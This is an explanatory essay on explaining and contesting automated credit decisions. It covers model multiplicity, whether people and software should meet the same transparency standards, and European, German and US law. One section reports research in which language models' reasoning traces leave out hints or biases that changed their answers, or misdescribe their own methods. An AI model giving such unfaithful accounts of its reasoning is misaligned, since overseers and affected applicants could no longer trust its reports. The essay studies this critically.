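Inspectability already covers the data, and Ana found her counterfactual by trying other values. She needs to see the data and try other values to know whether correcting an error in her file would get her the loan. The access has to be limited so that people can't work out the whole formula from the answers.

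The other two items go beyond retrospective transparency. They concern models the lender didn't use and facts it didn't have, so even a perfect account of how it reached its decision would leave them out.

### Equally good models that decide differently

Suppose two models each classify 90 of 100 past borrowers correctly but misclassify a different 10. The models are equally accurate, but their predictions differ for 20 borrowers, which is called predictive multiplicity. It arises because training involves choices that the data don't determine, such as the random numbers used to start the process.

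Ben's lender could measure it by training 100 models in the same way, varying only such choices. Say 60 of them refuse Ben and 40 accept him. If the correct decision is to accept him, 60 models are wrong. If it is to refuse him, 40 are. A lender that happened to end up with one of these models therefore had at least a 40% chance of deciding his case wrongly. In general, provided the recorded data are correct:

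chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that accept, share that refuse)

This is a strong reason to look at Ben's case again, but the bound describes the lender's procedure, not the refusal he received. The bound also applies equally to very different applicants.

| Models that refuse | Models that accept | Minimum chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 60 | 40 | 40% |
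| 10 | 90 | 10% |

If the lender has refused all three applicants, the last one has by far the strongest case, because nine in ten equally good models would have accepted him. But his bound is the same as that of the applicant whom nine in ten would refuse, so a lender should report how the models split as well as the minimum.

The lender should also train enough models. When models split evenly, the true minimum is 50%, but two models picked at random will agree half the time, suggesting a minimum of zero. Freiesleben and colleagues add that the lender must pick the models at random and without regard to the applicant's data, because otherwise it could pick ones that agree with its decision.

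Models can produce different decisions about Ben for two reasons. If their estimates of his risk all fall between 23% and 27%, he is close to the 25% threshold. If the estimates range from 5% to 60%, the training data contain little information about people like him, and he has a good argument for a closer look. If someone set the formula by hand, as may have happened at Ana's lender, there is no training to repeat, so this test isn't available.

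### Facts the model never had

The man with more than €300,000 in savings and a middling SCHUFA score could accept all his points and still argue that they left out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues call omitted facts overruling evidence if considering them would reverse the decision. They support the use of such evidence with a theorem that a decision-maker with ideal models does not make more mistakes on average when it considers additional evidence.

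This is guaranteed for the number of mistakes only when the threshold is 50%. Suppose Ben's lender, which refuses anyone above 25%, has 100 applicants who look alike and have a 20% risk of default. It accepts them all, and 20 default. New evidence then divides them into 40 people with a 5% risk and 60 with a 30% risk. The lender now accepts the 40, of whom 2 default, and refuses the 60, of whom 42 would have repaid. It makes 44 mistakes instead of 20, but their total cost to the lender is lower, because a 25% threshold implies that a default is three times as bad as losing a good borrower (2 × 3 + 42 = 48, against 20 × 3 = 60).

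In that example, the lender has the new evidence about every applicant. But applicants who appeal will mostly send evidence that helps them, so the lender has to allow for what they may have left out. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict.

They acknowledge that their proposals would burden the lender, which would have to train many models that all meet its standards of fairness, risk exposing trade secrets through queries, and answer everyone who sends in new information. They reply that without this evidence the right to contest could become meaningless, and that if an organisation can't support it, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision. Handling new information would be the hardest part to automate. Ana's formula has no term for savings, so if she sent the lender a bank statement, a person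 would have to decide how much it should count.

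## Whether people and language models can meet the same requirements

If a person at the lender decided how much Ana's savings should count, nobody could print out that person's parameters or replay the decision. Software may therefore face requirements that a loan officer would fail. Zerilli and colleagues call this a double standard and think it is hard to justify. Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument roughly like this:

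1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to demand this.

The argument relies on Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining something as a mechanism and explaining it at the intentional level, in terms of beliefs and desires. At this level, the lender's computer refused Ana because it "believed" she was a poor risk. Zerilli and colleagues think people need to give reasons for their practical decisions only at the intentional level, so software that makes such decisions should have to meet the same requirement.

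They support a legal right to explanation, concede that neural networks are harder to inspect than older methods, and think standards should rise with the stakes, whether a person or software decides. They also concede that a stricter standard for software would probably be justified if software became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Many systems could meet that condition because, as they point out, an organisation has little reason beyond efficiency to adopt software that decides no better than its staff.

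### What people know about their own reasons

Premise 1 depends on how well people can explain themselves. Zerilli and colleagues note that judges sometimes settle on a fair outcome first and then look for precedents to support it. Listeners may also fail to notice that a reason is weak. In a study they cite, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if she added that she had to make copies, even though this was true of everyone in the queue.

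People can also be sincerely wrong about their reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which participants confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices. Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to present the rejected photograph as the chosen one and asked people to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

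This "choice blindness" shows that people can invent reasons without realising it, but not that they always do, because the trick guarantees that the reasons are wrong. A loan officer with a written file and a list of criteria also has more information to draw on than someone comparing two faces.

People nevertheless feel that they understand human decision-makers better than software. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) reports three online experiments with about 400 people each. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm made a certain decision. Half of them had to explain the process in detail first.

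| Decision | Decider | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| How good a job applicant is, from a video interview | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Whether a scan shows disease | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

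Trying to explain the process lowered people's ratings of their own understanding by about 2 points for human deciders and about 1 point for algorithms. Bonezzi and colleagues think the fall is larger for humans partly because people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does the same. In another experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that it is very difficult. After participants tried to explain a judge's decisions, their ratings of how well they understood her fell by 1.38 points in the first group and 0.48 in the second. For an algorithm, the fall did not differ significantly between the groups.

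These ratings measure how well people think they understand. They suggest that a feeling of understanding is a poor reason to trust a loan officer more than a formula, but they can't show that the two are equally opaque.

### Reasons for a stricter standard

Hill disputes premise 2 but not premise 1. He argues that people can tolerate hidden human processes because these are stable, similar from one person to the next and relatively safe. Opaque software, he says, changes quickly, learns from very different sets of data and may follow its instructions in ways no person would. His extreme example is the fear that an AI system might turn the universe into paper clips. For an everyday example, he writes that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, but software could find new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

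The everyday example is more relevant to lending. An investigator would know to check whether a loan officer was prejudiced against certain accents, but might not think to check whether software marks down applicants who type without capital letters. Hill's claim that human opacity is uniform is less convincing, because fifty loan officers may have fifty different prejudices, while a single formula applies the same rule to every applicant. His argument is stronger if it relies on people's familiarity with human prejudice.

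Other philosophers object that reasons at the intentional level sometimes don't explain what went wrong. Before a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max crashed and killed 189 people, a faulty sensor gave the flight software a false reading of the plane's angle. In intentional terms, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. To prevent another crash, engineers also needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Likewise, if Ana learned only that the lender's system "believed" she had missed three payments, she wouldn't know whether a clerk or a bug caused the error. These critics add that people can examine and change a program more easily than a brain, and are more responsible for a program because they designed it.

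The same critics want a stricter standard for networks that rely on features nobody has words for. An image classifier might combine the colours of several pixels in a formula that predicts well but means nothing to anyone. Dennett allows talk of beliefs only where it helps to predict behaviour, and it may not help with such a classifier. An engineer can still explain some networks' decisions by changing a meaningful input, as in the earlier example of the missed payment. Where that isn't possible, a description of the network's design might be no easier to understand, so a stricter standard could mean not using the network.

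A defender of human deciders can also point out that giving a reason changes how people behave afterwards. If a loan officer tells Ana, "I refuse anyone with less than five years of history," the officer's colleagues will expect her to refuse the next such applicant, and she will probably try to be consistent. Philosophers call this mindshaping. In a follow-up to the face experiment, people who chose again later kept picking the face they had first rejected and then defended. In another study, experimenters misled people into defending the opposite of their own view on a policy, and many still held the new view a week later.

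This is a good reason to expect the officer's future decisions to match her explanation. But it can't make the explanation true of Ana's refusal, the decision that retrospective transparency is about. A lender can also hold software to a stated rule by programming the rule into it.

A different argument is that if an official owes it to Ana to give proper weight to everything relevant in her file, the official needs to know what the score already covers. Suppose she sees only "490" and a note of the missed payment. She might mark Ana down for the payment when the formula has already counted it, or ignore it because she wrongly assumes that the formula counted it. So an opaque score can stop her from considering Ana's case properly, even though she has the final say. The fact that her own thinking is opaque too doesn't answer this argument, because it doesn't help her use the score.

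Susienka makes a related argument, that someone facing a life sentence or losing cover for life-saving treatment deserves a decision from somebody who appreciates the stakes. Transparency would not meet that demand, because even if Ana's lender published its formula in full, the formula could not appreciate the stakes. The argument is therefore a reason to prefer human deciders whether or not they are transparent.

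### The comparison for each requirement

The comparison between people and software comes out differently for inspectability, decomposition and explainability.

A loan officer is much harder to inspect than the lender's formula. An auditor with complete records can rerun the formula exactly as it ran on the day of the decision. The auditor can read the officer's notes and question her, but can't return her to the state she was in that day and have her decide again. Premise 1 is therefore true of well-kept software, but premise 2 doesn't follow, because the officer's inability to replay a decision doesn't excuse the lender from storing one line of a spreadsheet.

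Simple software is also easier to decompose. The officer may say that the missed payment counted most, but she has no record of her weights. An auditor could give her 200 pairs of files that differ only in a missed payment. If she accepted 140 applicants without the missed payment and 90 with it, the missed payment would have lowered her acceptance rate by 25 percentage points. That would show her general tendency but not how much the missed payment counted in Ana's refusal. The formula gives an exact figure for that once the lender has chosen a baseline. For models whose factors interact, the figure depends on more conventions, but the lender can state them.

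The officer has an advantage in explaining the decision, because she can find out what Ana wants to know, avoid jargon and say why the lender cares about account age. But her account of why she made the decision may be wrong. A counterfactual explanation found by running the lender's system is true of that system, but Ana can't ask follow-up questions. The double-standard argument is strongest for explanation, because a short, true explanation from software may be as good as any the officer could give, and Ana would gain little from also seeing the parameters.

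### The reasons that language models give

A language model can answer follow-up questions in ordinary sentences, and its operator can keep records of what it did. Many models also write a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer. The model bases each word on the text before it, so the trace can influence the answer as well as describe how the model reached it.

Early tests showed that language models' written reasoning could leave out important influences on their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues (2023) put biasing cues into prompts, for example by attributing a suggested answer to an authority. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their written reasoning.

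In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to produce long traces. They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer suggested by the user or hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace acknowledged it. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a detailed trace may still omit what changed the answer. The researchers also found that when training led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

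Young gave the same kind of test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The share of influential hints acknowledged in the traces ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size. Some of the variation may come from the scoring, because in related work Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

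Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only about 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap too. Final answers are usually shorter, which may explain part of the gap, and a keyword doesn't prove that the model treated the hint as a reason. Even so, a lender that stored only the final answers could lose most of the evidence.

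Models can misdescribe their methods even when nobody has planted a hint. In 2025, Anthropic found that a model asked how it had added two numbers described the schoolbook method of adding the ones digits first and carrying the 1, although it had calculated the sum in another way. The model had probably learned to explain addition from human writing, which doesn't describe how the model itself adds.

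### Whether models can observe their own states

Some researchers hope that models can learn to report their internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets conditions for calling such a report introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. The model also can't simply infer the state from text it has already written, and it must register the state before or while reporting it. Researchers can test for dependence with "concept injection", in which they insert a pattern of activations into a model and ask whether it detects the pattern.

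There is some evidence that language models can report on changes to their internal states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes experiments that altered a model's hidden activations without changing the visible text. The experiments support a causal link between the alterations and the model's reports about them.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, warn that a model can give accurate reports for the wrong reason. Suppose a lender trains a model to state whether income affected its recommendation, and income matters mainly for self-employed applicants. The model could learn to mention income whenever a file contains the word "freelance". Its reports would often be right, but they wouldn't depend on how it had used income. Tang and colleagues found that ordinary training leads to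 this "causal bypass". When they altered internal values during training and taught the model to report the altered values, its reports became more accurate, most clearly on data unlike the training data.

Sceptics think many of the positive results have simpler explanations. A model can sometimes describe its own activations better than another model can, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this to the model's architecture, since it already works with its own internal representations and another model would have to translate them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate self-reports alone often can't establish introspection. It cites tests of grammatical judgement in which a model's apparent advantage at reporting on itself came largely from similarity between models. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

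These experiments don't yet help applicants much. A model might detect a concept that researchers inserted and still be unable to identify which line of Ana's file led it to recommend refusing her.

### What a trace shows when a model screens applicants

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that influence seven language models' decisions but that the models don't cite in their reasoning. The models decided who should get job interviews, university places and loans, and the loan decisions used 2,500 synthetic applications. The researchers' software generates a candidate factor, writes two versions of each application that differ in that factor, and gives both to the model. The researchers call the factor an "unverbalized bias" if it shifts decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model cites it in at most 30% of the cases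 where the decision flips. By "bias", they mean any systematic shift, whether fair or unfair.

All seven models had such biases. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than those with a majority religion, a net difference of about 92 approvals in 2,500. It cited religion in only 12.4% of cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its reasoning treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Five of the models favoured women in loan decisions, and two favoured formally written applications.

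The versions sometimes differed in more than the intended factor, and Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the proposed factors in a quality check. When they gave a model secret biases, their method found 85% of them. All seven models date from 2025, so newer models may have different biases.

An average effect doesn't show whether religion mattered in any one case. To find out, the lender would need to run both versions of that applicant's file many times, because a language model's answers can vary. Suppose a model recommends lending to Ben in 70 of 100 runs if his file says he is employed, and in 40 of 100 if it says he is self-employed. Self-employment counts against him, even if no trace mentions it. But he can't be sure that it caused his refusal, because the model also refuses him in 30 of the 100 runs in which his file says he is employed.

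Reasoning traces vary in the same way. *Thought Branches* (2025) examines how a small model, Qwen3-8B, decides whether to interview job candidates. It uses 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name, and groups similar sentences to find the factors behind the decisions. If a lender keeps only one trace, the reason in it might be missing from most of the other traces the model could generate for the same application.

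A trace is best treated as a record of text the model produced before its answer. It is most useful for finding mistakes. If the trace from an insurer's model mentions a police report that the claimant never submitted, someone should correct the mistake and run the case again.

A trace that never mentions Ana's religion is only weak evidence that it played no part in the decision. Traces from Grok 4.1 Fast, another of the seven models, often mentioned applicants' likely ethnicity and, in loan cases, described it as irrelevant, but that doesn't show that ethnicity had no effect. If a trace gives the missed payment as the main reason, the lender still has to remove the payment from the file and see what changes. The lender can also cut the trace short or insert an error into it to see whether the answer depends on the trace. Young reports that when Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude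 models, the effect varied substantially from task to task.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, checks whether a model's stated assessments are consistent with the résumé. It does not claim that consistent assessments reflect the model's internal computation. Such a check would catch an invented qualification, but a model could pass it by citing a real one that did not influence its decision.

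An auditor may therefore need access to the model itself. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that models used in hiring can infer a candidate's demographic group from cues such as college affiliations and become biased without any sign of it in their reasoning. The researchers found patterns in the models' activations that correlated with race and gender, and neutralising these patterns reduced the bias to under 1% in most tests and under 2.5% in all. They needed the activations to correct this hidden bias, though Zerilli and colleagues are right that an applicant would have little use for a list of them.

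## What the law requires after a decision

A developer may let researchers study a model's activations, but a person refused a loan usually learns only what the law requires the lender to tell them. European, German and American rules each require parts of inspectability, decomposition and explainability, from different organisations and at different times, but no major law adopts the three as a set.

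### What the GDPR gives people

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR mostly serve prospective transparency, because they require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and about the likely consequences, around the time they collect or obtain the data. Article 15 lets people demand a copy of their data later, along with information about the logic, which Article 15(1)(h) describes in the same words as Articles 13 and 14. The organisation normally has one month to answer.

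Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, state their view and contest the decision.

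Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention explanations, but Recital 71 includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no duty by itself. Partly for this reason, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of a specific decision.

Ana's refusal falls under Article 22 if no officer seriously reviewed it, since Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. She has a right to a copy of her data, "4, 1, 2", however the lender decided, and that data is one of the seven things an inspector needs.

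### The Court of Justice and the €10 phone contract

A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian woman, identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. A court in Vienna asked the European Union's highest court what information the agency had to give her.

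In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of the result it reached. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in a form that person can understand. The complexity of the system does not excuse the organisation from this duty.

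The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. If the agency gave the phone company a worse profile than the one it showed CK, she is entitled to see the worse one, and the agency has to explain how it arrived at that profile.

The judges also held that an organisation cannot meet the duty merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Ana's formula is short, so it might pass if the lender sent it with her data and the threshold. For profiling like CK's, the judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The judges left open how many of these the organisation must give and who picks them. Ana's lender could reasonably argue that it had complied by telling her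 only that she needed four more years of history.

The judgment does not require decomposition. An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted CK to receive the formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value, but the Court of Justice did not adopt this list.

The judges also did not adopt the expert's proposal that the agency list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether hers was consistent with them. The Viennese court had asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can establish that it is accurate. The judges answered that people can check their own data under another part of Article 15, but they did not require that the person be able to verify the explanation. If two lenders sent Ana identical letters and only one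 was truthful, the false letter would be unlawful under this judgment, but she would not gain a way to tell which one it was.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy freed it from telling CK anything more. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps by its owner to keep it secret. A credit agency's formula may well qualify. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would compromise a business or trade secret.

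The Court of Justice rejected that general exclusion. If an organisation considers information protected, or if an explanation would reveal other people's data, the organisation must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court may allow only partial disclosure, but it should not leave the person with nothing.

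Suppose Ana's lender claims that its parameters are secret. A judge could read the formula, confirm that a missed payment deducts 60 points, and let the lender send Ana only the records that would have passed. Ana would then have an explanation, based on a rule that someone independent had inspected. Similarly, Cofone and Strandburg would let an auditor see what applicants cannot. In the Houston case, by contrast, the American court was prepared to let the company keep its secrets and to overturn the policy that relied on them.

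Article 58 of the GDPR lets authorities demand any information they need for their work, without waiting for a dispute about secrets. But they can inspect only what still exists. If the lender overwrote the version it used to refuse Ana, neither an authority nor a judge could replay the decision.

### What a German court meant by weight

Two months after the CK judgment, a German regional court turned the suggestion about different data into a detailed order. The published text of LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) shortens the defendant's name to "S.", but the description fits SCHUFA. The claimant had applied to several banks for consumer loans of about €3,000. They all refused, some without giving a reason and some citing her poor score.

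For each of 19 occasions on which the agency had sent out her scores, the court ordered it to disclose the scores, the data it had used, and the weight of each item. It defined the weight of an item as the score that would have resulted without it. For Ana, the order would produce these figures:

| Item left out | Score without it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The missed payment | 550 | +60 |
| One of the two enquiries | 505 | +15 |
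| The account | 410 | −80 |

With an additive rule, this amounts to decomposition against a baseline of all zeros, and it explains the refusal no better. LG Bayreuth thought the figures would help people avoid harming their scores. They show Ana how much an enquiry lowers her score, but not that two years without one would be enough to avoid a refusal.

When factors interact, as they do in Ben's case, the figures found by leaving out one item at a time add up to more than the total. Each figure still correctly shows what would have happened without that item. These figures are counterfactuals, although they are called weights, and they are more useful to Ben than Shapley values.

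The court anticipated that leaving out one item at a time could hide the effect of similar items. If a lender deducts 100 points for unpaid bills, however many there are, someone with three unpaid bills would see no change when any one was left out, and might conclude that none mattered. The order therefore requires the agency to group similar items that make no difference alone, and to give the score without the whole group. This requirement does not cover dissimilar items, so if an unpaid bill and an insolvency were each enough to bring a score down to the minimum, both would appear to have no weight.

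The claimant had also asked for the method of calculation. The agency relied on a 2014 ruling in which Germany's highest civil court treated scoring formulas and weights as trade secrets. The Bayreuth judges said that a formula would be useful to competitors but not to an ordinary person. They did not think anyone could rebuild the system from the figures they had ordered the agency to disclose, and they suspected that the agency's market position came more from the many companies that report data to it than from its software.

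That is plausible for a model with hundreds of attributes. But with a rule like Ana's, the order would reveal every parameter, because dividing each change by the number of years, payments or enquiries left out gives 20, 60 and 15.

The court awarded the claimant €3,000 for feeling powerless because she did not know which data counted for or against her. It accepted that the banks might well have refused her even if the agency had followed the rules.

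### Whether someone has to be refused first

SCHUFA sends a score to a bank, and the bank decides whether to grant the loan. People who wanted an explanation could find that the bank had no formula to explain and that SCHUFA denied making any decision. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in December 2023, in an earlier case about SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party's choice to make, carry out or end a contract depends substantially on the score.

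That raised the problem of how a customer could prove what a bank's decision had depended on. LG Bayreuth required the claimant to show that companies had turned her down, and then presumed that the score was decisive, since banks pay for scores and rarely review refusals of small loans individually. Other courts were stricter. In July 2025, OLG München refused to prohibit automated scoring where the claimant had not shown a decision that substantially relied on the score (*Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025), although that case was about stopping the scoring, not explaining it.

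The higher regional court in Dresden took a broader view in 2025. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026), the court ordered the agency to disclose the weighting of the most important criteria and the data behind each person's basic score, without establishing whether any of those scores had substantially influenced a company's decision.

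On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, in cases I ZR 227/25 to 230/25, set these rulings aside because that finding was missing. It also made the finding much easier to obtain. If a person shows that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an adverse decision followed at around the same time, a court will presume that the score was decisive. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026) points out that SCHUFA can rebut this presumption. It might do so by showing that a bank turned someone down because of the applicant's income.

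The judges left open whether SCHUFA must disclose weights. According to Presse Augsburg's *Bundesgerichtshof hebt Urteil zu Schufa-Auskunftspflichten auf* (2026), they sent the cases back to the court in Dresden, which must make the missing findings and then decide how far the right to information extends. They did find SCHUFA's 2023 reply letters inadequate. The letters listed scores, rating levels and probabilities in tables and referred people to the internet for the rest. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that SCHUFA nevertheless welcomed the ruling as confirming its practice on central points.

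The main objection to the ruling is that people get the deeper explanation only after a score has harmed them. Someone who plans to buy a flat next year and wants to know why her score is low has no right to the calculation until a company turns her down. She could apply for a loan she expects to be refused, but with a score like Ana's, the application would lower her score by another 15 points. The objection also has some support in EU case law, which treats access to data as a way for people to check that an organisation is processing their data lawfully. They may want to check this before anything has gone wrong.

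The wording of the GDPR best supports the ruling. Article 15(1)(h) refers to the automated decisions described in Article 22, which must seriously affect the person. The Court of Justice also held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest such a decision, and someone who has not been refused anything has nothing to contest yet. Opponents of the ruling can cite the words "at least in those cases" in Article 15(1)(h), which might allow a wider right but do not clearly create one.

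So the ruling seems correct about the GDPR as it stands, and the presumption makes the right usable. A claimant can prove the timing with her data copy, which shows when SCHUFA sent a score and to whom, and the company's refusal. She can easily obtain both. The objection is better as an argument for changing the law, and the German parliament had already changed it.

### Germany's new scoring provision

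Since 20 November 2026, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act has regulated scoring in Germany. The provision took shape in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report recommending amendments to a consumer credit bill. Parliament passed the bill two days later, on 17 April. An organisation that produces scores covered by the section must tell the person, on request:

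- which of her data and which criteria it used
- how it weighted the categories of criteria, and the individual criteria, that influence the score most
- how informative her particular score is
- which scores it produced and who received them

This comes closer to requiring all three kinds of transparency than anything in the GDPR. The data, scores and recipients help people inspect the decision. The organisation must also store, for one year, the information it needs to answer a request. Companies told the government that this storage was the main change for them, because some had kept the data for much shorter periods. They may use the stored information only to answer such requests, so the section would not justify an archive like SCHUFA's.

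The weights are a form of decomposition, but the section does not specify whether they describe the model in general or the person's own score. An agency could report that payment history generally counts for more than account age, but that kind of average describes people with unusual records poorly. It could instead report how many points this person lost on each criterion, and compared with whom. The duty to answer in clear and simple language favours the second reading, since the person wants to understand her own score, but a court may have to decide.

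For informativeness, the committee suggests giving a Gini coefficient, which measures how well scores separate people who default from people who repay. It is 0 if the scores do no better than chance and 1 if they separate the two groups perfectly. However, the Gini coefficient describes the whole system, while the section concerns the particular score. A system can work well for most people but badly for the self-employed, and one overall figure would not show Ben this. The committee adds that an agency should compare the person's score with those of other parts of the population. LG Bayreuth had rejected a request for this kind of information, remarking that a probability is a probability.

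According to Reuters, people do not have to prove under the new law that a score harmed them. The text supports this, because the duty to disclose falls on whoever produces the scores and does not depend on the person having been refused something. SCHUFA might still argue that the whole section is an exception to Article 22 and so covers only scores that determine a decision, but that is hard to reconcile with a duty to disclose every score and every recipient.

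People can also challenge a score-based decision, state their view and have a human decide. The Bundestag committee's cost estimate assumes 20,000 challenges a year at 15 minutes each. Fifteen minutes is enough to correct a clerk's typing error in the record of a missed payment, but hardly enough to work out how much Ana's savings should count.

The section also bans certain data from scores altogether, including age, sex, social media activity, payments into and out of bank accounts, and addresses. Disclosing the criteria helps people notice violations. It is unclear whether the ban on address data covers how long someone has lived at an address, which earns up to 94 points in SCHUFA's new score. LG Bayreuth had doubted that a similar phrase covered the number of someone's previous addresses.

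UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new data protection rules* (2026), citing Der Spiegel, reports that SCHUFA is expanding its free data copies to include the data used, the most heavily weighted criteria and a measure of forecast quality. This applies to old-style scores that companies request from 20 November 2026. Banks can keep using those scores until the end of 2028 at the latest, so the new duty will matter most for these older scores, which people have found hardest to understand.

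### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Ana's formula might not count as an AI system if someone set its parameters by hand, because the Act is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The same formula could fall under the Act if the lender had trained it.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically while they run. The logs have to help identify risks, let the provider monitor the system after selling it, and let the organisation using it monitor its operation. The Act lists what the log must contain for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, including the input that led to a match, but it has no such list for credit systems. A lender's log could therefore meet the stated purposes and still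 lack the input or threshold needed to replay the decision about Ana. Organisations generally have to keep the logs for at least six months, and authorities can request them, but Article 12 gives Ana no right to see them.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives Ana a right to an explanation. If an organisation makes a decision using the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision seriously affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. If an officer had properly considered Ana's refusal before confirming it, she could still ask what part the score had played. Article 86 does not mention weights, and it applies only where EU law does not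 already provide the same right.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind, including those in Article 12, to 2 December 2027, so the Act does not require lenders to build such logs until then.

The delay's effect on Article 86 is less clear. The European Commission's proposal would have postponed three sections of Chapter III, which include Article 12. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, whose general starting date was 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule defining those systems is in the postponed part. The proposal would also have exempted high-risk systems in use before the new date unless their design later changed significantly. A lender could therefore argue that Ana cannot rely on Article 86 before December 2027, or even after that if the system stays the same. The argument is strong, although the date for Article 86 itself did not move.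 Until a court rules on it, Article 15 of the GDPR is a safer basis for her request.

### The American list of reasons

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, normally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application. The statement must name the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The duty applies whether software or a loan officer made the decision, so it avoids the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues criticise.

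The official commentary on Regulation B addresses the choice of baseline more directly than the European rules do. A lender that refuses an applicant based on a score can find the principal reasons by identifying the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of people who just passed or of all applicants. The commentary also accepts other methods that give similar results.

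For Ana, suppose again that applicants who only just passed average 4.5 years, 0.5 missed payments and no enquiries, and that all applicants average 8 years, 0.1 missed payments and 1 enquiry.

| Average used | Account age | Missed payment | Enquiries | Two principal reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | −10 | −30 | −30 | Missed payment, enquiries |
| All applicants | −80 | −54 | −15 | Account age, missed payment |

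Both notices would be lawful, but Ana could not tell from either which comparison the lender had made. The lender need not give her the points, the threshold or the direction in which a factor counted, so "length of credit history" is enough. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is also unlikely to help applicants. But the lender must name the factors it actually scored, even if their connection with repayment is not obvious, and it may not leave out a principal factor.

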